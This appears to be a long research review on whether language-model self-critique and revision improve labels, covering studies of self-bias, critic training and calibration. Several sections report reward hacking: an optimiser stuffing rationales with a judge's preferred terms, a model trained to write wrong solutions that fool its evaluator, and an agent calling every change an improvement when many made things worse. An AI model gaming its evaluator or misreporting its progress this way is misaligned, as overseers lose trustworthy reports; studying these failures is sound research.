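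In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic check. They took 100 English translations from a separate translation system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini rewrite them in their own words, without trying to improve them. The rewritten translations scored worse on an automatic quality measure, but all three models overrated them more than the originals, which GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated. A model can therefore score a text higher for being in its own style, even when the text is no better.

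Better instructions may not fix a critic like this. Wahi rewrote a code judge's instructions four times, adding stricter definitions, score limits for known defects and a checking step, but these changes never raised exact agreement with the reference scores above the initial 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% only when the judge had to write its rationale before its score. That gain is small (28 matches out of 54 instead of 25), and another model had produced most of the reference scores.

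The clearest example for step 3 comes from the same report. One judge checked whether an agent's rationales for its findings in contracts agreed with those of human reviewers. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every rationale opened with a set preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of rationales that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding defects did not change. The contract sets with this kind of judge were small, mostly 16 to 19 cases, but a jump of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The optimiser could also try many prompts and keep the best, which makes it more likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses than a few rounds of critique would be.

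### Scores and quality over several rounds

The best-known test of the whole argument, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay and wrote feedback. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Both had the same scoring guide, with marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail and the writer's voice, plus an overall mark. Human raters with a background in the humanities used the same guide. Three marked each draft, and none marked two drafts from the same sequence of revisions.

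When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its marks for the originals were similar to the human raters' marks. Its marks then rose well above theirs and stayed high in the last round, while the human marks fell. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, which have the most definite rules. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but the human marks for its later drafts rose too.

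Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 mark each draft without the earlier drafts or the feedback, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. This counts against their explanation that the judge in the loop gave generous marks because it was the same model as the author and shared its blind spots. A fresh copy should have had those blind spots too. Perhaps the judge in the loop gave generous marks because its context showed that the author had followed its advice.

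That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence either. Pan and colleagues varied whether the judge and the author saw one earlier round or three. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and larger with three than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even when the judge saw three. But with only 23 essays per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gap. Whatever the cause, a developer should trust a score from inside the loop less than one from a copy of the model that has not seen the earlier drafts.

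Essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so a rising score can't be checked against an answer key. Xu and colleagues studied tasks with more definite standards. They call a model's tendency to overrate its own output self-bias, and they measure it with two statistics. The first is mean inflation. If *ŝ*ᵢ is the score that the model is expected to give its own output *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the true score, then

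bias = (1/*n*) Σ (*ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ).

Large errors in one direction can cancel many small ones in the other, so a bias of zero may hide a lopsided pattern. The second statistic, distance skewness, detects this. Writing *x*ᵢ for the error *ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ, and measuring symmetry around zero,

skewness = 1 − Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / Σ|*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ|,

where both sums run over all pairs, including each output paired with itself. Skewness is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if every error has the same size and direction. For example, a model that overrates four outputs by one point and underrates a fifth by four points has a bias of 0 and a skewness of 0.375.

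Xu and colleagues found that six models all overrated their own translations, and that the overrating grew over ten rounds of revision. The models translated into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. The researchers estimated the true score with an automatic measure that compares each translation with a reference translation. The problem was worse in GPT-3.5-Turbo and the three open models than in GPT-4 and Gemini.

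As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from before revision and 50 from the tenth round for each of three models:

| Model | Bias, before → after | Skewness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 → 14.6 | 0.452 → 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 → 21.9 | 0.803 → 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 → 17.6 | 0.455 → 0.766 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations, but by another automatic measure they had become more fluent and easier to understand. This is very close to what the second view predicts.

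In one case, the Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it backwards, as healthy rats developing diabetes. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he elaborated" but left the mistake. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

Whether critique caused the inflation is less clear. The procedure kept a revision only if the model's own score for it went up, which favours drafts the model overrates as well as drafts that are better. Xu and colleagues found that selection alone can have a large effect. LLaMA2-7B overrated its translations by 8.75 points on average when it translated each sentence once, and by 20.9 points when it produced 32 translations and kept the one it scored highest, with no critique or rewriting.

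Quality can also improve while the gap widens. In another task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write a text using about 30 given concepts. Over five rounds of revision, the share of texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to 20%, but the model's own estimate rose faster.

Larger model size reduced self-bias, which levelled off after the fifth round in LLaMA2-70B but kept growing in the 7B and 13B versions. Feedback from a scorer with access to the reference translation also reduced self-bias, and it made the translations better.

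### Newer models

The models in these experiments are long out of date. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found similar gaps, although none had people mark successive drafts as Pan and colleagues did.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to win more sign-ups, which were counted by a simulator the agent had no access to. In all 54 cycles the agent called its change an improvement, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed level or fell. Many edits could be expected to fail because the agent couldn't see the simulator's formula, but its reports didn't distinguish the failures from the successes. Park and Choi also tried a stronger model as a judge, which read the full text, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Of the changes this judge accepted, 44% made things worse. On a second task, where the text alone was enough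 to tell whether the agent had succeeded, the judge accepted no false improvements.

Heavy optimization against an evaluator can make a model's solutions more persuasive but less correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve problems from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions, without an answer key. Accuracy rose at first, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Supplying reference answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A few rounds of rewriting involve far less optimization against a critic than this training did, and accuracy improved in the early stage, when the model had been optimized less.

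Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested something closer to ordinary revision. They gave models their own previous answer and an instruction such as "improve it", and continued for 12 turns. On coding tasks, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT-OSS-20B's programs that passed their tests was highest on the first turn and often near zero by the fourth. When the instruction asked for readable code, Gemini's readability rating of GPT-OSS-20B's programs still rose from 8.64 to 9.10. But the models no longer saw the original task after the first turn, so correctness may have fallen simply because they lost track of what the code had to do.

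On difficult mathematics problems, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 turns, and it reached about 82% when the instruction asked for more detail on each step. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against step 4. However, 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model on problems that Javaji and colleagues chose for their difficulty. Gemini judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the longer write-ups may also have persuaded it to accept some wrong answers.

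### Does revision make models sound surer?

A rationale can also persuade by sounding certain. Researchers usually study this through calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They calculate the expected calibration error by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the differences, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has an error of 0.20.

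In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured models' stated confidence before and after up to five rounds of self-critique. On average across four models, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better on mathematics, and accuracy did not noticeably improve. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on one set of factual questions rose from 0.195 to 0.238. Qwen's confidence rose over the rounds, but Llama's fell. The prompt asked the models to look for ambiguities and gaps in their reasoning and to adjust their confidence, so an ordinary request to improve a rationale might have a different effect.

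Two other studies measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, which is a number readers don't normally see. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two small models became more overconfident as they revised their answers to multiple-choice questions. *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.30 when it was asked "Are you sure?" Repeating the original question instead avoided most of that increase.

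However, calibration error can grow even when confidence falls. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, accuracy fell from about 70% to 45%. If the model was overconfident at every level, as Krishna and colleagues' description suggests, its average confidence fell less, from about 87% to 75%, so it became more overconfident.

The evidence on stated confidence is thin. Only Zong and colleagues measured it before and after critique, and they used models that are now old. None of these studies compared how confident a model sounds about its wrong labels before and after revision, which would be the most useful comparison.

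Current models can sound sure when they are wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and 23% accuracy. The experiment used only three texts and involved no revision, so it shows that confidence can mislead readers but not that revision makes this worse.

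### Revision as a way to persuade

Anyone who holds the second view also has to explain why revision would make rationales more persuasive. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) tested which features make rationales persuasive. They showed language models two arguments on the same side of a controversial topic and asked them to choose the better one and explain why. Human raters then compared the rationales for persuasiveness. The most important feature was contrast, meaning that the rationale also covered what was wrong with the other argument. Length came second. Among rationales of similar length, contrast still mattered, but introducing new information did not.

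They then tried two ways of making Llama2-7B-chat's rationales more persuasive. In one, the model judged whether its rationale was persuasive and rewrote it if not. In the other, a new prompt simply asked for two sentences in favour of the chosen argument and two against the other. GPT-4 compared the results with rationales from other models and ranked them from 1 to 9, with 9 the most persuasive:

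| Llama2-7B-chat rationales | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.31 |
| Evaluated and refined | 5.15 |
| Prompted for contrast and detail | 6.65 |

Prompting for contrast and detail improved the average rank by 2.34, and refinement improved it by 0.84. The averages cover only 30 pairs of arguments, and the ranks varied widely, so each average has a standard error of about half a rank. The improvement from refinement could therefore be chance, but the improvement from prompting probably wasn't.

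This weakens the second view more than it supports the first. If a critic is poor at identifying correct labels, it may be just as poor at identifying what will persuade a reader. A model that wrongly rates its rationale as persuasive will not revise it. The researchers had already worked out what persuades people and put it in the new prompt, so the prompt did not depend on the model's judgment.

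The experiment has limits as a test of persuasion. GPT-4 did the ranking in this part, and it mostly agreed with people about which models were more persuasive, but disagreed when the models were close. The model that revised the rationales was also small and is now old, and a stronger one might revise better. Elaraby and colleagues kept only pairs for which every model had chosen the argument that human annotators preferred. All the rationales therefore defended the reference label, so the experiment could not show whether revision makes a wrong label easier to accept.

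## The case that it depends on what the critic knows

People who hold the third view think that, in general, revision makes labels more correct when the critique contains information about the truth that the draft lacked. In the rose example, a critique could object that the people insulted, everyone who prunes in July, must include some members of the forum. Rereading the comment won't settle whether that breaks the rule, because the moderators decide what the rule covers. An earlier ruling that insults to unnamed groups may stay would settle it. The critic can get such information from outside during revision, as with the ruling, or from earlier training, where reference labels taught it what errors look like.

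Stated this loosely, the view can't be wrong, because any successful revision can be credited to an informative critique. A testable version predicts that changing only the critic's knowledge, while keeping the same reviser, will change the gain. The view also has to account for the satisfiability results, where models fixed at least half of their wrong answers with no outside help. A thorough check can evidently supply information too, at least where the answer is easy to check.

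### How good a critic has to be

Suppose there are two possible labels, and the reviser switches every label that the critic flags and leaves the rest alone. Let *h* be the share of wrong labels that the critic flags, and *e* the share of right labels that it flags by mistake. The repair rate is then *h* and the break rate is *e*, so the break-even rule becomes

*h* / *e* > *a* / (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the initial accuracy. In other words, a flagged label has to be more likely wrong than right.

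If 90% of 1,000 labels are right, a critic that flags 60% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones will flag 60 wrong labels and 90 right ones. With two possible labels and a reviser that switches every flagged one, accuracy falls to 87%. If access to the moderators' past rulings halved the critic's false alarms, it would still flag 60 wrong labels but only 45 right ones, and accuracy would rise to 91.5%. With more than two possible labels, the critic has to be better still, because the reviser may replace a wrong label with another wrong one.

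A formal proof checker such as Lean is the limiting case. It accepts every valid proof written in its language and rejects every invalid one, so revising a proof in response to its errors never breaks a valid one. However, it can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

### Where the help came from in early experiments

Some of the early disagreement about self-correction arose because researchers compared procedures that had different information. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, drawing on a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues. Two of the successful experiments from 2023, by Kim and colleagues and by Shinn and colleagues, used the correct answers during revision. *Self-Refine* instead used weak prompts for the first answers, which left more room for improvement than good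 prompts would have.

Using the correct answers can raise accuracy a lot even if the critique is useless. If a program uses the answer key to reopen only the wrong answers, the break rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. With yes-or-no labels, switching each reopened answer once would bring accuracy to 100%. A developer who has the reference labels doesn't need a model to produce them, so such a result provides little evidence about practical labelling. Huang and colleagues found that the gains vanished without the key.

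Outside information doesn't guarantee a correction either. Kumar and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Olausson and colleagues in which strong models could not fix their faulty programs when they saw test cases without the expected outputs.

### Telling a model what to fix

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests the third view most directly, by varying how much the reviser is told. It uses 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam, humanities questions from South Korean universities, and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about ten on average, such as whether an answer states a certain intermediate result. GPT-4.1 marks each item, and it agreed with experts 90% of the time on a sample they also marked. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

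After the first answer, each model had four more turns. In the unaided condition, the prompt told it to keep refining or to stop if nothing was left to improve. In the guided condition, the prompt listed the items that the last answer had failed. For two models there was also a condition in between, in which the prompt gave the whole checklist without marking the failures. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed:

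| Model | First answer | Unaided, fifth turn | Whole checklist, fifth turn | Told its failures, fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not tested | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not tested | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best unaided score of the 34 models, at 31.3%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn when it was told where it had failed. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the contrast, since Claude's first answers satisfied 64.5% of the individual items. But unaided revision raised that share by only 0.3 points, while guided revision raised it to 99.5%.

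Some of this help gives the answer away. Lee and colleagues wrote the feedback by turning each failed checklist question into an instruction, so "Does the response accurately…?" became "The response should accurately…". For a question about who played White in a chess game, one item checks whether the response identifies the right player, and failing it tells the model only that its answer is wrong. But for a biology question about which three of eight numbered examples of mimicry are correct, a checklist item includes the answer, "1, 4, and 8", so a model that fails the item is given the answer in its feedback.

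In the middle condition, giving the model the whole checklist closed about two-thirds of the gap between unaided and guided revision, for both models. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. That's probably right, but the checklist also passes on part of what the reference answer contains, because for most problems language models drafted it from that answer and the researchers then edited it. A model given the same checklist before its first attempt might have done just as well without revising.

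In another condition, models were told about only half of the checklist items. They fixed most of the faults they were told about and made little progress on the others, as the third view predicts. But the experiment shows only that models can use good information, and someone still has to supply it. When there are only two possible labels, nobody can tell the model that its label is wrong without also revealing the right one.

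### Training a model to correct itself

If no one can supply the information during revision, training might supply it beforehand. CAMEL's judge, for example, learned from reference labels to reconsider its verdicts. SCoRe, an earlier method by Kumar and colleagues, used an answer checker during training but not during testing.

The researchers first tried the obvious approach of collecting successful revisions and training the model to imitate them. This failed in two ways. The model learned to fix the kinds of mistakes in the collected examples, but after training it made different ones. It also learned to leave its answers unchanged. When the examples included right answers that stayed right, one version scored 55.0% on both attempts and changed no answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

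Ordinary reinforcement learning ran into the second problem as well. A model can earn full reward on its training problems by correcting a poor first answer or by giving a good first answer and repeating it, and the models drifted towards repeating. SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, it rewards right second answers while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so that there are still mistakes to correct. In the second, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

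*s*₂ + α(*s*₂ − *s*₁),

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. A repair therefore earns 1 + α, a right answer that stays right earns 1, a wrong answer that stays wrong earns 0, and a break costs α.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave these results, in percent. The repair and break rates are calculated from the published shares.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Break rate |
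|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Imitating paired wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer only | 61.8 | 59.4 | not given | not given |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 15 | 2 |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points: revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points with SCoRe and lowered it by 11.2 without it. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. For a developer deciding whether to use revision, the more relevant figure is the 2.6 points that learning to revise added over the 61.8% reached by the same kind of training on a single answer. Revising also doubled the number of answers to generate.

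Revision looks better when compared with resampling. Voting over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Drawing only 16 solutions and revising each once before the vote raised it by 10.5 points. These models are now old, but later work has kept the basic idea of rewarding the change between answers.

### Training a separate critic

The critic can also be a separate model. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model answers, a second critiques the answer, and the first revises it. Reinforcement learning trains only the critic.

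The researchers first rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was right. The critic then mostly encouraged the other model to keep its answer, which prevented breaks but achieved few repairs. When they rewarded repairs more than preserved answers, the critic urged changes more often, which achieved more repairs but did not prevent enough breaks. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other, so *h* and *e* rose or fell together.

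Critique-RL therefore teaches judgment first. In stage one, the critic earns a reward for saying correctly whether the answer is right. In stage two, it earns a reward when the revision is right, plus a smaller one for continuing to judge correctly. Here are the accuracies after revision for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, where CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the outcome of the revision:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
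|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.7 |

The gain was smallest on AQuA, a multiple-choice test and so the closest of the three to labelling. Critique-RL's critic also judged answers less accurately there, at 78% compared with 85% on MATH and 90% on GSM8K. The separate first stage contributed less than the account of timid and aggressive critics might suggest. Leaving it out lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH only from 48.6% to 47.6%. The drop was probably small because stage two also rewards correct judgments. Xi and colleagues did account for the extra computation, and found that a given number of rounds of answering, criticising and revising was more accurate than a vote among three times as many independent answers.

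Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found that a critic can score well at judging answers without helping much to correct them. They trained one on about 10,000 example critiques and tested it on answers to AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest. It judged 80.6% of the answers correctly, up from 51.8% before training, but revision raised the answers' accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues blame shallow critiques that reached the right verdict for poor reasons and gave vague advice. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because if the tested answers were typical, about 86% were wrong, and a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored higher.

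RefCritic adds a second reward. The critic earns one point for a correct judgment and, if it correctly calls an answer wrong, up to one more point according to how many of eight revisions come out right. At test time, the answering model revises only the answers that the critic calls wrong. With comparable amounts of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-14B reached these accuracies, in percent:

| Critic | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
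|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 45.8 |
| The same model, untrained | 14.5 | 45.8 |
| Trained on example critiques | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| Rewarded for judging | 19.6 | 53.6 |
| Rewarded for judging, then also for revisions | 21.2 | 55.7 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from the reward for judging. With a stronger base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the reward for revisions added almost nothing. This fits the third view well, since the reward for judging only teaches the critic which answers match the reference.

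However, some of the improvement may come from extra computation, which would fit the first view. The Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning. Rewarding a critic for successful revisions also encourages it to solve the problem itself and write the answer into its critique. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might give away the solution, but only from the examples they used before reinforcement learning.

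A good critic may be more useful for filtering than for revision. The DeepSeek model scored 49.1% on AIME 2025 with one answer and 56.3% after critique and revision. A plain vote of eight answers scored 61.6%, and a vote that left out the answers the critic rejected scored 65.2%.

### Rewarding each change of answer

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, worked with tasks closer to labelling, namely closed-form questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The model answers, receives a short comment that challenges the answer, supports it or asks for a check, and then answers again. The comment never contains the solution. A judge compares both answers with the reference, and the reward depends on the transition:

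| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy after the comment averaged 45.4% across the three fields. It rose to 47.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers, 48.9% with a version that added written critiques, and 55.6% with ReCrit. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 38.2% to 51.5%.

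Part of ReCrit's score comes from a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks the final option. Xu and colleagues describe it as a way to tidy up the output, but it clearly changes answers. Converting their counts for the 9B model into repair and break rates gives, in percent:

| System | Accuracy after revision | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even |
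|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.4 | 5 | 6 | 46 |
| ReCrit without the extra model | 53.0 | 15 | 4 | 81 |
| ReCrit with the extra model | 55.6 | 25 | 10 | 72 |

The extra model raises accuracy on these questions, where fewer than half of the first answers are right. If the same rates held for a labeller that starts at 80% accuracy, the full system would lower accuracy by nearly 3 points, while the version without the extra model would leave it about the same. That version would be the safer choice for most labelling work.

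Rewarding transitions seems to matter. In the same series of tests, the gain from revision was 0.2 points when the reward depended only on the final answer and 4.2 points when it distinguished the four transitions. Under the final-answer reward, repairs and breaks both became more common and nearly cancelled out.

### The cost of rewarding only the final answer

Training a model to revise can also weaken its first answers, as Lin and colleagues showed with the arithmetic behind the break-even rule. Rearranged, the formula for accuracy after revision is

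*r* + (1 − *r* − *b*)*a*.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, each extra point of initial accuracy adds only 1 − *r* − *b* points of final accuracy, where *r* is the repair rate and *b* is the break rate. With a repair rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%, that is 0.65 points. The model therefore gains less from avoiding mistakes as it gets better at repairing them. Rewarding improvement alone is worse, because better first answers leave less to gain from revision and so lower the reward.

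Both reward schemes described earlier can reward a model more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. ReCrit gives 1.0 for a correction and 0.6 for being right twice. In SCoRe, the rewards for the two answers add up to 1 + α for a correction and 2 for being right twice, so a correction gets the larger reward when α is above 1. In practice, this did little or no harm to first answers. SCoRe's were 60.0% correct with or without the bonus. Those of ReCrit's 4B model were about 1 point less accurate than before training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made them about 2 points more accurate. ReCrit also aims its updates mainly at the second answer, which limits the effect on the first.

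In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, too, the first answers stopped improving but did not collapse. That is still a loss, because the same training could have improved them, and a developer who skips revision to save money gets only the first answer. Their alternative, CoFiRE, rewards correct first answers and increases that reward if accuracy falls too far below a reference model's. A revision that corrects a wrong answer earns 1 point, and one that makes a correct answer wrong loses 1.5. Because one network both answers and revises, CoFiRE also removes the part of each revision update that conflicts with the update for first answers.

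On three tests of video understanding, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave first answers that were 4.1 points more accurate than under the final-answer reward, and final answers that were 3.7 points more accurate. Revision therefore added less accuracy than it did under the final-answer reward, even though the final answers were better.

### Critics that know less than the reviser

A critic can know something useful even if it is the weaker problem-solver. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had small models criticise the answers of larger ones, with no extra training. On 60 contest mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B got 71.7% right alone and 75.0%, or two more problems, after a critique from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40.0% itself. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a critic with 3.8 billion parameters raised Phi-4-14B's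 score from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain was much larger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

It's unclear how much of this the critiques explain, because Jin and colleagues did not have the strong model revise without one. They did reuse critiques that had earlier turned a right answer wrong. With 16 attempts at each GPQA question, the strong model alone got at least one right answer on 83.8% of the questions. The figure rose to 90.4% with the ordinary weak critiques, but the harmful ones wiped out that benefit (83.3%). On IFEval, the model scored 88.0% even with harmful critiques, against 77.8% alone, which suggests that much of the gain came from having a second attempt.

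Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would have if it could see a good critique. They kept a critique only if it passed a relevance check and the revised answer was correct. They present the method as suited to cases where reliable labels are scarce, but this filter needs an answer key or something equivalent, because the reference answers determine which of the weak critic's suggestions the strong model learns from.

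### Critics that help human labellers

The reviser can also be a person. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. These models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist.

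If a critic invents a bug, a labeller who believes it may reject code that works. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. A reviewer can run the code or trace it by hand before accepting a complaint, but someone deciding whether a forum comment is hostile has no such test. An invented fault would be harder to dismiss there.

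## Whether a model can find the errors in its own rationale

The critics in CAMEL, Critique-RL and RefCritic used reference labels to learn which answers tend to be wrong. Most developers who ask a model to criticise its own rationale have no such critic, so the model has to find its errors by itself.

### Detection, location and repair

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into three tasks. Detection means deciding whether a solution is wrong, location means naming the step where the first error occurs, and repair means producing a new solution with the right answer. In the rose example, the model detects an error when it doubts that the comment is a breach, locates it when it points to the claim that the comment calls another member an idiot, and repairs it by allowing the comment.

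The three views of revision differ mainly on whether a model can detect its own errors. People who think revision corrects labels must assume that the model can tell whether its draft is right by rereading it. People who think revision mainly persuades expect the critic to respond to tone and tidiness, and so to accept a wrong rationale that reads well. The third view is that the model can't detect the error unless the critique adds something the draft lacked. People who hold any of these views can accept that a model often fixes an error once someone has pointed it out. For yes-or-no labels, detection is nearly the whole problem, because fixing an error only means switching to the other label.

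### With and without the answer key

The best-known evidence against self-correction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose GPT-4 result Reitich later reworked. They prompted the model to answer a question, write feedback on its answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds.

In one condition, a program used the answer key to reopen only wrong answers. In the other, the model had no key and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K's school arithmetic and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Accuracy, in percent, was:

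| Model and test | First answer | With the key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

With the answer key, GPT-4 corrected four of its nine arithmetic errors. Without the key, it had 13 fewer right answers out of 200 after two rounds of revision.

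Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses among the other four would include the right one half the time. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors, so nearly all of the benefit could have come from the program telling it to try again.

The drop to 38.1% may partly reflect the feedback prompt, which came from earlier work and told the model to "find problems with your answer", implying that there were some. Wrong options in CommonSenseQA tend to be loosely relevant to the question, so a model told to look for problems can usually find a reason to switch. Huang and colleagues therefore tested three prompts with more neutral wording on two other models. After one round, Llama-2-70B's arithmetic accuracy fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, and GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0%. The size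 of the loss depended heavily on the wording, but no prompt improved accuracy.

Milder requests, by contrast, can make a model change too few answers. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) showed six models their earlier answers and encouraged them to refine those answers for up to five rounds. When the questions had fixed options, the models rarely changed their choice, so they kept their right answers but also most of their wrong ones. When the same questions called for free text, the models corrected more answers and also spoiled more. Most of the corrections came in the early rounds, and later rounds did more damage. A critique prompt can therefore make a model switch too often or too seldom, and either can happen without the model identifying which of its answers are wrong.

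Huang and colleagues also weakened earlier claims for self-correction by comparing debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with a plain vote. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 response scored 76.7%. Three copies debating for two rounds, which took nine responses, reached 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Debate therefore improved on a single response, but by less than a vote using the same number of responses.

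The second comparison changed the first prompt. On the *Self-Refine* task of writing a text from a list of concepts, revision had raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. The original prompt did not make clear that the text had to include every concept, but the feedback step included a question about missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The earlier gain had come from giving the model a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear.

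### Telling the model where the error is

Huang and colleagues concluded that models can't judge their own reasoning, but their procedure tested finding and fixing errors together. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four kinds of puzzle, at least three people marked the first faulty step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, a program marked most of the solutions.

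Five models then tried to identify the first faulty step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy. Only PaLM 2 checked its own solutions. The others looked for another model's mistakes, which ought to be easier than finding their own.

Tyen and colleagues asked models to judge a whole solution at once, to give a yes or no on each step, or to write out their reasoning before each yes or no. The more the models had to write, the more often they reported a mistake in a solution that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check is another chance to raise a false alarm. If so, a critic told to look harder may catch more wrong answers but will also flag more right ones.

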